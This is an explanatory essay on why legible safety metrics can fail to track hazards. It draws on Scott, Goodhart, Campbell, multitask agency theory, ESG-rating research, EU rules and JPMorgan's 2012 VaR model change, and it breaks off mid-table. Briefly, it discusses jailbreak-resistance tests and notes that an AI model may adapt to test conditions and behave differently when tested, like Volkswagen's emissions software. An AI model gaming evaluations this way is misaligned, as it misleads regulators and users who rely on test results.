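# When AI safety measures are easy for regulators to read but do not track danger

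## Why regulators want safety measures they can read

An assurance metric is a number, grade, document or certificate that someone offers as evidence that a system, or the organisation behind it, is acceptably safe. Examples include crash-test stars for cars and hygiene grades for restaurants. In artificial intelligence, these metrics include scores on safety tests, the amount of computing used to train a model, published safety policies and auditors' reports. Lawmakers have begun to attach legal duties to several of these. Regulators rely on such metrics because they usually cannot observe the danger directly. They therefore depend on a metric's validity, meaning how closely it rises and falls with the hazard, or source of harm, that it stands for.

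A jailbreak-resistance score is one safety measure that regulators can easily read. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and a jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around the refusal. A tester, who may work for the developer or an outside firm, gives the model a fixed list of jailbreaks and counts how many it refuses. A model that refuses 970 out of 1,000 scores 97 percent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need some way to verify that a company's safeguards exist. These readers can see that a score of 97 percent is higher than 91 percent without understanding the model.

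The hazard is that people will get dangerous help from the chatbot, but the score covers only the attacks on the list, so it misses any invented later. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this kind of test to illustrate how a measure becomes less reliable as developers tune their models to pass it and new attacks make the list obsolete.

Regulators find it hard to examine an AI system directly because much of the relevant detail is confidential, often for good reasons, and takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products anyone can use, which rarely show the conditions of a company's tests or whether it left out a bad result. Regulators in this position want safety measures that are short, standard and checkable.

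### Legibility and its side effects

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes early modern states that knew very little about their subjects' land, harvests or even names. They replaced tangled local customs with standard units that a stranger could record and compare. Scott called what these states wanted legibility. For a safety measure, legibility is how easily an outside official can read, compare and check it without expert knowledge of the thing it measures. Scott compared the states' records to abridged maps, because they covered only what interested the official, and warned that a state can remake the territory to fit the map. Foresters in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, for example, reduced the forest to its timber yield, then replanted it to suit their tables, in straight rows of trees of one species and age. Their timber figures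 were accurate throughout, but they left out the soil. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), says that the new forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, then declined steeply after using up the soil that the old forest had built.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, saw a related change in the 1990s, when British organisations were rearranging themselves so that an auditor could inspect them, largely by producing more quantitative measures of their own performance. A case study of his work, written for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money auditing. This promised attention to outcomes and to whether policies worked, but in practice tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and cost. At its worst, this kind of auditing becomes box-ticking,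 in which staff complete the required steps and file the documents but nobody tests whether the risk has changed. It is harder to say how often this happens. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses critics' complaints that the original argument centred on the UK, offered no underlying mechanism, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means picking cases because they show the effect. Cases picked that way cannot show how common the effect is. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) also allows that auditing may add value as well as subvert it.

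Goodhart's law concerns what happens after officials have settled on a measure. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each bank picked the monetary aggregate, one of several ways of counting money, that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart writes that he would have expected some decline after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but in most countries the worst breakdown came in the aggregate that the bank had chosen. He based his law on this pattern: a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later shortened it to: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had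 meant his original remark as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A metric may still help up to a point, since *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to cases where people push a metric so far that further effort does no good or does harm. Goodhart also notes, though retellings often omit it, that authorities want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the result.

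Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, arrived at a broader version at about the same time. According to Campbell's law, relying heavily on a quantitative indicator in public decisions puts people under pressure to corrupt the indicator, and also corrupts the activity it was meant to monitor. Some American police departments faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other burglaries, possibly including some that other people had committed. This raised the clearance rate but made justice worse. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell conceded that most of this evidence was anecdotal. He also compared voting with the census in Chicago, where officials took elaborate precautions with voting and very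 few with the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on the vote count, while very little had depended on the census until recently.

### Ten units of effort

A measure can go wrong in this way even if everybody is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Paying for the measured tasks makes people work harder at them but draws attention away from the rest. The paper's main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

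The same reasoning applies to a firm under safety regulation. Suppose the firm has 10 units of effort to divide between documents and hazard testing, meaning a real search for ways the product could hurt someone. Each unit put into documents adds 1 to the firm's safety score and cuts expected harm by 0.2. Each unit put into testing adds only 0.1 to the score but cuts expected harm by 1.

| Units on documents | Units on hazard testing | Safety score | Cut in expected harm |
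|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

If the firm puts *d* units into documents and the rest into testing, its score is 1 + 0.9*d* and its cut in harm is 10 − 0.8*d*. Each unit it moves from testing to documents raises the score by 0.9 and reduces the cut in harm by 0.8. A firm that profits only from the score puts all ten units into documents. It then gets the best possible score and the smallest cut in harm in the table, even though its documents are genuine and help a little.

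A pass mark reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose the regulator requires a score of 5. A firm that cares about harm, and still spends all 10 units, puts about 4.4 into documents to reach the mark and the rest into testing, and cuts harm by about 6.4. A firm that wants its certificate for the least effort puts 5 units into documents and none into testing, and cuts harm by 1. Both score exactly 5, so an official who reads only the score cannot tell them apart.

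Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. They prove this for a home-repair contractor whose job is worth nothing without some unmeasured work, such as attention to detail. In their model the contractor can shift effort freely between tasks, so any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to put all of it into speed, and the best bonus is zero. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding others that compete with it for time.

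That result depends on assumptions that may not hold for a regulated company. The contractor in the model will do some work without a bonus, and will divide it however the employer prefers. Some teachers and builders are probably like that, but a company racing its rivals to release a product is less likely to be. If the regulator stopped rewarding documents, the company might put the spare effort into the product instead of into hazard testing.

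The advice can also reverse. When work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the measured task. For example, engineers who have to write down how a system might fail could find it easier to test for those failures. The value of a documentation rule therefore depends on whether the writing helps with testing or takes time away from it.

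### Three explanations for a gap

Officials sometimes adopt a score that does not track the hazard because it takes less effort than a better measure. In other cases, firms may have found ways to raise their scores without reducing the hazard after officials adopted the measure, or no better measure may have been available. Each of these explanations leaves different evidence.

Selection for legibility means that officials chose a measure because they could read it, regardless of how well it tracked danger. If that explains the gap between the measure and the danger, the gap should exist from the first day, before any firm has had a reason to adapt. But an early gap would also appear if officials adopted a crude measure because they had nothing better. Documents from the time are stronger evidence, the strongest being a consultation or early draft showing that officials had a measure that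 tracked the hazard more closely but dropped it because it was too awkward to administer.

Gaming, by contrast, means improving the measure without reducing the hazard. It shows up over time, when a measure that tracked harm reasonably well stops doing so once money or permission depends on it. Scores then improve while the harm stays the same. One check, drawn from Goodhart's example of central banks, is whether similar measures that nobody targeted kept their old relationship to harm. Another is to compare behaviour during the test with behaviour outside it. Issues in Science and Technology recounts how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over. The essay argues that AI carries a further risk, because a model can adapt to test conditions without any engineer telling it to. A gap between behaviour inside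 and outside the test could then look like gaming even though nobody at the company intended it.

Officials may also have chosen a measure because nothing better existed. Testing this requires knowing what specialists could measure at the time and what officials did afterwards. If officials switched when a more valid measure appeared, they had probably used the old one for lack of an alternative. If they kept the old one for years because everyone was used to the form, selection for legibility more likely explains why it survived, though perhaps not why they first picked it.

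More than one of these explanations can apply to a single case. The Directory, which governed France in the late 1790s, taxed houses by their number of windows and doors. An assessor could count these by walking around the house, and the count was a fair guide to its size. Peasants then built and altered their homes to have as few openings as possible, and Scott says in the Cato Unbound essay that the damage to rural health lasted for more than a century. This looks like selection for legibility followed by gaming. But the case for selection for legibility rests on Scott's guess at what the tax's inventor "must have reasoned", and a tax office of the period may have had no affordable way to measure houses from the inside.

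### The case for readable measures

Officials still have good reason to want measures they can read. Scott, whose book is mostly about disasters, calls state simplifications "as vital to the maintenance of our welfare and freedom" as they are to a despot's plans, and credits them with making public-health measures and relief for the poor possible. The Cato Unbound essay gives the example of a Connecticut road that people in Guilford call the Durham Road. People in several other towns use the same name for their own roads to Durham. The name works well enough locally, but when someone is hurt in a crash, the ambulance dispatcher has to ask which Durham Road they mean. The Guilford road is Route 77 on the state's maps, and using that number would avoid the confusion.

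When outsiders cannot see in, powerful insiders can benefit. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), pointed to the tenants of Flavius Apion, a late Roman landlord whose hired men beat those who displeased him. The emperor Justinian's state could see little of the countryside, which left the tenants under the power of Apion, who also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. Scott makes the compatible point that officials who cannot find their own bearings can be manipulated by the local guide they rely on. A regulator who can understand an AI system only by asking its developer is in much the same position.

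Readable measures also have practical advantages. An official can enforce a numerical limit without first settling what "safe" means, and a buyer can compare two products. A company that fails can ask for a re-run or challenge the arithmetic, which is much harder to do when the finding rests on an inspector's judgement. A published limit also applies equally to every firm, including any that a minister favours. Expert judgement may track a hazard more closely, but it is slow, scarce and easier to influence in private. The Issues in Science and Technology essay is mostly critical of measurement, but it grants some of these advantages in discussing the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into legal categories by risk. According to the essay, the categories make an otherwise unmanageable job manageable, so long as nobody mistakes them for a full account of the risk.

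Whether a particular measure is worth having therefore depends on its details, and four questions bring most of them out:

- Who reads the measure, and what do they decide with it?
- What does it record: paperwork, promises, behaviour in a test, or injuries and losses?
- What independent record of harm exists?
- Why did officials choose it?

The first two questions are easy to answer for the jailbreak score. Regulators, customers and insurers may all read it, and it records refusals on a fixed list of prompts. The question about the choice of measure needs a paper trail of the kind described above. The last question is whether an outcome check is possible, meaning a comparison of the measure with harms or failures that somebody else has recorded. AI has little to compare against so far. Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and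 Technology, which found that testing before release had grown sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. Finance has had longer to accumulate failures. Banks' risk models can be compared with trading losses, and ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, can be compared with what those companies later did.

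## ESG ratings and what they follow

ESG ratings cover matters such as how much a company pollutes, how it treats its workers and how well its board supervises managers. A fund manager who cannot visit hundreds of factories can buy a rating instead. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, date the first rating agencies to the 1980s, when their clients were specialised investors, including faith-based organisations. Large financial data companies later bought many of the agencies. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors, with over $100 trillion between them, had signed a commitment to use ESG information in their decisions.

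Investors pay for most ESG ratings. With credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default, the borrower pays and can shop around for a flattering grade. Berg and colleagues say that ESG raters avoid this problem. That may be too generous, since the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which governs ESG raters, also describes a business model in which companies buy the ratings.

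An ESG rating agency gathers facts from company reports, public records, questionnaires and the news. It turns these facts into indicators, such as how often accidents happen or whether the company has a code of conduct, and combines them into a score. Outside groups now publish scorecards of AI companies that are made in much the same way.

Unlike the safety measures that regulators use, ESG ratings are read mainly by investors, and a company does not need a good score to stay in business. But several agencies rate the same companies, so researchers can compare the ratings with each other and with public records of harm.

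### Six agencies and 924 companies

Berg and colleagues obtained ratings from six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) and all 709 indicators behind them. For 2014, the main year of their analysis, 924 companies had a rating from every agency.

The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Agencies agreed least on governance, where the average was 0.30. Berg and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.99 for credit ratings by converting the letter grades in an older dataset to whole numbers, but this figure is only a rough illustration.

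These differences matter to anyone who acts on the ratings. Another agency rated some companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average. In an earlier draft of the paper, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) found that only 15 of 924 companies were in the top fifth of all six agencies' ratings, although each agency's top fifth held about 184. That is still far more than the 0.06 companies (924 × 0.2⁶) expected if the ratings were unrelated, so the agencies must be picking up something in common, though it need not be good conduct.

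### Scope, measurement and weight

Two agencies can rate the same company differently for three reasons. They may cover different topics, as when only one of them looks at lobbying (scope divergence). They may measure the same topic with different indicators (measurement divergence). They may also give the same topic different weights in the final score (weight divergence).

Berg and colleagues illustrate measurement divergence with labour practices, which one agency might judge by staff turnover and another by the number of labour-related court cases. In an invented example, company X loses 8 percent of its staff a year and faces 12 court cases, while company Y loses 30 percent and faces one. Rater A judges labour practices by turnover, and rater B by court cases. Both raters give each company 6 out of 10 for the environment and average that with its labour score.

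| Company | Staff turnover | Court cases | Labour score from A | Labour score from B | Overall from A | Overall from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 12 | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Y | 30% | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Rater A prefers company X and rater B prefers company Y because one judges the treatment of workers by staff turnover and the other by court cases. Neither has a fact wrong. Both indicators are reasonable but have obvious weaknesses, since turnover is high in seasonal trades even when the employer is decent, and court cases are rare where workers cannot afford a lawyer. An investor who saw only the overall scores could not tell that the whole disagreement came from the choice of indicator.

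In this example, all of the gap is measurement divergence. If rater A also scored lobbying, part of the gap would be scope divergence. If rater B based 80 percent of its total score on labour practices instead of half, part would be weight divergence.

Real ratings differ in all of these ways at once, so Berg and colleagues had to separate them. They sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, taxes and product safety (the 2020 draft had 65), creating a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same topic. For each agency, they averaged the indicators within a category to get a category score. They then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced the agency's published rating from those scores. The estimated formulas accounted for 79 to 99 percent of the variation in the ratings.

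With scores and weights in hand, they could split the gap between any two ratings:

- **Scope** is the part that comes from categories only one of the two agencies covers.
- **Measurement** is (*C*ₐ − *C*ᵦ) × *w*\*, summed over the shared categories. *C*ₐ and *C*ᵦ are the two agencies' scores, and *w*\* is a single set of weights fitted to both. Because the weights are identical, only the scores can cause a difference.
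- **Weight** is whatever remains.

The 2020 draft compares two ratings of Barrick Gold, a mining company. Refinitiv rated it 0.52 standard deviations above the average company, and KLD rated it 1.10 below. Measurement accounted for 0.77 of the roughly 1.6 gap, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41. About a third of the gap came from one category, remuneration, where KLD scored the company much lower than Refinitiv did.

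Across all pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56 percent of the divergence, scope for 38 percent and weight for 6 percent. Measurement's share rose to 60 percent when Berg and colleagues used another organisation's categories, and scope mattered as much as measurement when they used a different statistical technique. Weight contributed least each time, so getting the agencies to agree on how much each issue matters would do little to bring their ratings together.

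Berg and colleagues accept that agencies may reasonably differ over scope and weight, since investors care about different things. They find measurement divergence more troubling, at least for anyone who thinks ratings should rest on facts that others can check. Agencies do disagree about some of these facts. Public records show whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the agencies' scores for this correlated at only 0.59. According to the 2020 draft, the correlation was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated, so a company that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

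### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence follows a pattern that Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. An agency that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others. This resembles the halo effect in psychology, where a good general impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities.

"Aggregate Confusion" measured the rater effect, the tendency of an agency's overall view of a company to influence its scores in individual categories. It tested how much of the variation in category scores different information could explain. The company's identity alone explained 22 percent. Adding the company's typical result in each category raised this to 47 percent, and adding how each agency generally scored that company raised it to 62 percent. The rater effect is the last increase, of 15 percentage points.

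One possible cause is that agencies assign some analysts to a company instead of a topic, so an analyst's opinion of a company's human rights record may affect its product safety score. Another came up in Berg and colleagues' discussions with S&P Global. Some raters send companies a questionnaire and will not give a good score on an indicator if the company leaves the matching question blank, however well it performs. A company with staff to fill in long forms would then score better across many categories. Berg and colleagues do not establish which explanation is right. The second matters more for the validity of the ratings, because it would mean that part of the score reflects a company's willingness to answer questions.

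### When companies disclose more

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, as measured by a Bloomberg score. They used ratings of 5,637 companies by MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics between 2004 and 2016, a total of 30,700 company-year observations. Credit ratings and analysts' profit forecasts generally show the opposite pattern, with more agreement about companies that disclose more.

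Companies that disclose a lot might be harder to rate for some other reason, such as their size, so Christensen and colleagues controlled for size, industry and other characteristics. They also looked at changes within the same company. In a further test, they compared companies affected by new disclosure rules with companies elsewhere, since countries and stock exchanges made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Disagreement over the affected companies tended to rise by comparison after a rule came in. This is better evidence that disclosure causes disagreement, because the companies did not choose the timing.

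Christensen and colleagues think raters agree about companies that don't disclose information because the raters use similar rules of thumb. When a company does not mention an issue, raters are likely to assume the worst if the issue is important in its industry, and to fill in the industry average if it is minor. But when a company publishes a figure, such as its rate of injuries that keep people off work, each rater has to decide whether that figure is good or bad, and raters can use different benchmarks. The more a company publishes, the more of these decisions raters have to make.

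A later version of the study also compared different kinds of indicator. In a summary for the blog of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi report that agencies disagree less about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of women it employs. Christensen and colleagues worry that this could encourage agencies to focus on inputs, even though a policy may not change anything.

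An outsider can easily check whether a policy exists, and two agencies that check will usually get the same answer. An agency criticized for being inconsistent could therefore make its ratings look more reliable by giving more weight to policies and less to results, which would be a form of selection for legibility. Christensen and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not show that agencies have done it.

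Raters disagreed less about American companies that published ESG reports than about those that did not, according to a study that the accounting professor Michael Kimbrough and three co-authors describe in *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies could choose at the time whether to publish a report. Raters disagreed less when reports were longer and more when their tone was more positive. The association between reporting and lower disagreement was stronger when an outside party, especially an accounting firm, had checked the report. Ratings were also more consistent for companies that followed the more advanced levels of the Global Reporting Initiative's reporting standards.

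These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Christensen and colleagues measured how much companies in many countries disclosed, in any form, while Kimbrough and his co-authors looked at whether American companies volunteered a report. Companies that volunteer may already be easier to rate, so the American result is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Still, a report with standard definitions and an outside check would plausibly leave raters less to disagree about than loose figures. Christensen and colleagues conclude that raters need to agree on what good performance is and how to measure it before more disclosure will help.

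Standardising raters' methods seems to increase their agreement modestly. In the 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues rebuilt the ratings with the same scope and weights for every agency. After a statistical adjustment, the average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.63, which still left a good deal of disagreement over measurement.

### Comparing scores with legal records

None of these studies tests whether a highly rated company behaves better. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, came closer by comparing investments with records of what companies had done. They identified 147 American mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018, and compared the companies in them with those in 2,428 other funds that the same institutions ran in the same years. Differences between institutions therefore could not explain the results.

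The companies in the ESG funds had more violations of labour and environmental law, paid more in fines, and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. But they were also more likely to publish their emissions voluntarily and had higher ESG scores on average.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal then found that companies that disclosed more or received more news coverage had higher scores. The scores did not correlate with companies' legal compliance records or actual emissions, so a company could apparently raise its score more by publishing its emissions than by keeping them low.

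Legal records are an imperfect measure of harm because they include only violations that an authority noticed and pursued. Large companies also have more sites where something can go wrong and publish more, so size could affect both sides of the comparison. Size is less likely to explain the emissions result, which takes revenue into account. The ESG funds also held 27 percent more technology stocks than the other funds, and technology companies do not usually have high emissions for their revenue.

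A more serious objection is that many ESG ratings were never meant to measure good conduct. MSCI says that one aim of its ratings is to measure a company's resilience to ESG risks, meaning risks to the company itself. A chemicals firm with a bad pollution record but excellent lawyers might be resilient in this sense. Raghunandan and Rajgopal reply that the funds promised something else. They read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample, which held 97 percent of the money, and found that 22 contained language treating ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a stock without mentioning the financial consequences. They accept that some funds may have considered only financial risk, which could explain part of the result.

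The reply is convincing about the funds but applies less to the agencies. If MSCI sells a measure of financial resilience and a fund manager uses it to pick socially responsible companies, the manager has misread the rating. There is some evidence that ratings do track financial risk. Raghunandan and Rajgopal mention a 2021 working paper by Chava and colleagues, who found that companies with higher ESG ratings had lower downside risk, though not better returns. A rating might therefore be a fair guide to investors' losses even if it is a poor guide to workers' injuries. People who see only an ESG score cannot tell which of these risks it measures.

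Berg and colleagues found that three of the six agencies collected data on environmental fines, but the estimated weight of those fines was zero in all three ratings. The fines therefore had no separate effect on the final scores. The same information may still have entered the ratings through another category. KLD's rating, for instance, did respond to toxic spills.

The agencies already held data on fines, so a lack of better data cannot fully explain why the ratings do not track conduct, at least for legal compliance. Companies can game the ratings by disclosing more without changing their behaviour, but these studies do not show that the ratings ever tracked conduct well and then stopped. The explanation that the ratings were chosen because they are easy to read fits investors' behaviour fairly well. Raghunandan and Rajgopal note that investors have long used the scores to save the cost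 of gathering information. In April 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, listed too much reliance on composite ESG scores as a sign that a fund had not done enough research.

### Agreement and accuracy

The low correlations do not prove that the ratings are bad, and higher ones would not necessarily make them good. Suppose that differences between companies' ratings come from three independent sources: the companies' real conduct, errors that every agency shares because they all read the same company reports, and errors particular to one agency. The correlation between two agencies' ratings then equals the share of variance due to conduct and shared errors together. The correlation between a rating and real conduct is the square root of the share due to conduct alone. The table gives two invented cases.

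| Variance from conduct | Variance from shared errors | Variance from one agency's errors | Correlation between agencies | Correlation with conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0% | 46% | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The correlation between agencies' ratings does not show how well the ratings track companies' conduct. Agencies that disagree as much as the real ones do could each be a decent guide to conduct, and an investor could do better still by averaging their ratings, because their separate errors would partly cancel out. Agencies whose ratings correlate at 0.90 could be nearly useless, and averaging them would hardly help. Finding out which case is closer to reality requires checking ratings against outcomes, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal attempted to do.

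Shared sources do seem to produce agreement. KLD and MSCI have had the same owner since 2010 and probably use similar data. In the 2020 draft, their category scores had an average correlation of 0.69, while the other agencies' correlations with KLD ranged from 0.12 to 0.21. Christensen and colleagues' silent companies are another example, since raters seem to agree about them because they know so little. Close agreement doesn't protect credit raters from error either. The 2020 draft cites research by Griffin and Tang, who found that credit agencies departed from their own models and were too optimistic about collateralised debt obligations (investments built from bundles of debt).

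Credit raters can discover their mistakes because borrowers eventually default or repay. Berg (2025), in an article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, argues that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome like this, so they will keep diverging. One investor may care most about carbon and another about child labour, and no later event will prove either wrong.

ESG ratings can teach only a limited amount about AI safety. A regulator worried that a chatbot will help someone build a weapon has a much clearer idea of what to measure than an investor looking for "good ESG performance". If an AI safety score fails to track that harm, disagreement over values does not explain the failure. The narrower findings about ESG ratings apply more readily, because the problems they describe can affect any organisation that is judged on its own documents.

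### What the EU requires of ESG raters

The European Union began applying its rules for ESG raters on 2 July 2026. Agencies now need approval from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to offer ratings in the EU. ESMA supervises them directly and can demand information, inspect their offices and fine them. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* page, existing medium and large agencies had to give notice by 2 August and apply for authorisation by 2 November. They may continue to operate while ESMA decides. Small agencies can use a lighter regime for three years.

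Most of the duties described in the preamble to the European Union regulation concern openness and independence. Rating agencies should publish their methods, models and main assumptions, along with the limits of their data, and review their methods at least once a year. The business that issues the ratings should not also do consulting or auditing, so that nobody is tempted to sell a company advice on improving its score. A company may ask to see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result.

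Some of these duties address problems that the research identified. An agency should say whether its rating covers financial risks to the company, the company's effect on society and the environment, or both. That would help a fund manager avoid mistaking a company's resilience to financial risk for good conduct. The EU would also prefer separate environmental, social and governance ratings. Agencies that combine the three should disclose the weight of each. Disclosing the weights helps readers, although differences in weight accounted for only 6 percent of the disagreement that Berg and colleagues found.

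The regulation does much less to ensure that ratings are accurate. Its preamble calls for methods that are rigorous and "capable of justification", which is the closest it comes to addressing whether a rating works. But it also leaves the choice of method to the agencies and bars interference with the content of their ratings. In its original proposal, the European Commission likewise promised to make methods more transparent but not uniform. An agency whose scores mostly reflected the length of company reports could probably comply if it described its method openly and applied it consistently. The right to correct factual errors makes the data more accurate, but a rating based on correct facts can still fail to track harm, as the example of staff turnover and court cases showed.

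ESMA also had to write the regulation's detailed standards. After a public consultation in 2025, it removed or clarified parts of its drafts that people might find too burdensome or ambiguous, according to its *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025). The EU was trying to simplify its rules more generally at the time. ESMA's revisions show that ease of administration influenced the standards, but they are weak evidence of selection for legibility because they do not show that ESMA gave up a measure that would have tracked harm more closely. The final rules on what agencies must disclose and how they must separate their activities appeared on 28 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026).

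The EU has respectable reasons for its restraint. If officials defined good ESG performance, they would be settling questions of value for investors who disagree about them. Berg argues that common standards for what companies disclose would help, but that regulating how agencies interpret the information might hold back innovation. He and his colleagues had earlier suggested that regulators require every agency to sort its data into the same categories. Investors could then compare agencies on a category such as product safety and buy that part of the rating from whichever agency did it best.

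Such a system would also make it easier to test ratings against outcomes. Nobody can say what overall result a good ESG score should predict, but emissions, workplace injuries and legal penalties are all recorded. Each year, an agency could compare its past scores in these categories with the companies' later records and publish the results.

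## JPMorgan's approved risk model of 2012

Banks' risk models are easier to check against events than ESG ratings, because a bank that underestimates its risk tends to lose money, and its accounts record the loss. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for one of its trading portfolios. The bank's own reviewers approved the model, which halved the estimate of the portfolio's risk. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

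Nine months earlier, American regulators had told banks how to prevent this kind of failure. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7. It deals with the harm a bank can suffer by acting on a faulty model or using a sound one for the wrong purpose. Regulators replaced it in 2026.

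The regulators wanted developers to state a model's purpose, justify its design, check its data and test it. Other staff, with no stake in the result, should then validate it in three ways:

- They examine the design and the evidence behind it (conceptual soundness).
- They check that the bank has set the model up properly and still uses it as intended, for example by comparing its results with another model's (ongoing monitoring).
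- They compare its estimates with what later happened (outcomes analysis). Testing forecasts against a stretch of results that the developers did not use is called back-testing.

The bank's board and senior managers should supply the policies and resources for this work, and its internal auditors should check that it happens. Throughout the letter, the regulators return to the idea of effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed people who can get a model changed. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who fully understands a model may still lack the influence to stop a trading desk from using it.

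### Value at risk

The JPMorgan model calculated value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, excluding the worst few outcomes. For a simple 95 percent VaR, an analyst calculates what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the past 100 trading days. If the six largest losses, in millions of dollars, are 30, 22, 17, 14, 12 and 10, the one-day VaR is $10 million, because losses exceeded that amount on five of the 100 days. The VaR would still be $10 million if the largest loss had been $300 million.

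JPMorgan used a variant of VaR that gives more weight to very bad days. The OCC's chief examiner at the bank said it averaged the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. If daily results follow a bell curve, that average almost equals the ordinary 95 percent VaR. The bank expected to lose more than its VaR on 12 or 13 days a year. Both methods assume that markets will keep behaving as they have recently.

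VaR appeals to managers because it reduces a complicated portfolio to one dollar figure that they can check against a limit. JPMorgan's executives received the figures every day, and the bank recommended VaR in its annual report as a consistent way to compare risk across businesses.

### A breached limit and a new model

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the fullest account of the case. The investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Four former employees in London refused to be interviewed, so most of what is known about the traders' motives comes from what they wrote and said at the time.

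JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It put most of the money in safe bonds, but a team in London also traded credit derivatives. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014) explain in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* that these work rather like insurance. One side pays regular premiums and the other pays out if a named company defaults, though neither has to own any of the company's debt. The bank described the derivatives portfolio as a hedge against defaults by its borrowers. The net amount insured grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011.

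In December 2011 the bank told the investment office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. This total determines how much capital, or shareholders' money that can absorb losses, a bank must hold. Banks usually reduce the total by selling risky assets. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, proposed cutting it by $13 billion by the end of March and expected $7 billion of that to come from changing the models.

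JPMorgan was already developing a new VaR model. Its designer, Patrick Hagan, was a mathematician who worked with the traders and reported to Martin-Artajo. He had never designed one before, and told the investigators that he felt rushed.

On 16 January 2012 the investment office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank exceeded its limit for four days. The investment office's chief risk officer wrote to the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the most important remedy was the new model, which would cut the office's VaR by 44 percent. On 23 January Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon replied to the request, "I approve". He later told the investigators that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, on the advice of his risk managers.

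The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it from 27 January. The investment office's VaR for 27 January fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its holdings were the same.

The gap between the two models' results widened as the traders bought more. The table combines the Subcommittee's figures with the first-quarter figures in GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*.

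| Period | VaR under the old model | VaR under the new model |
|---|---|---|
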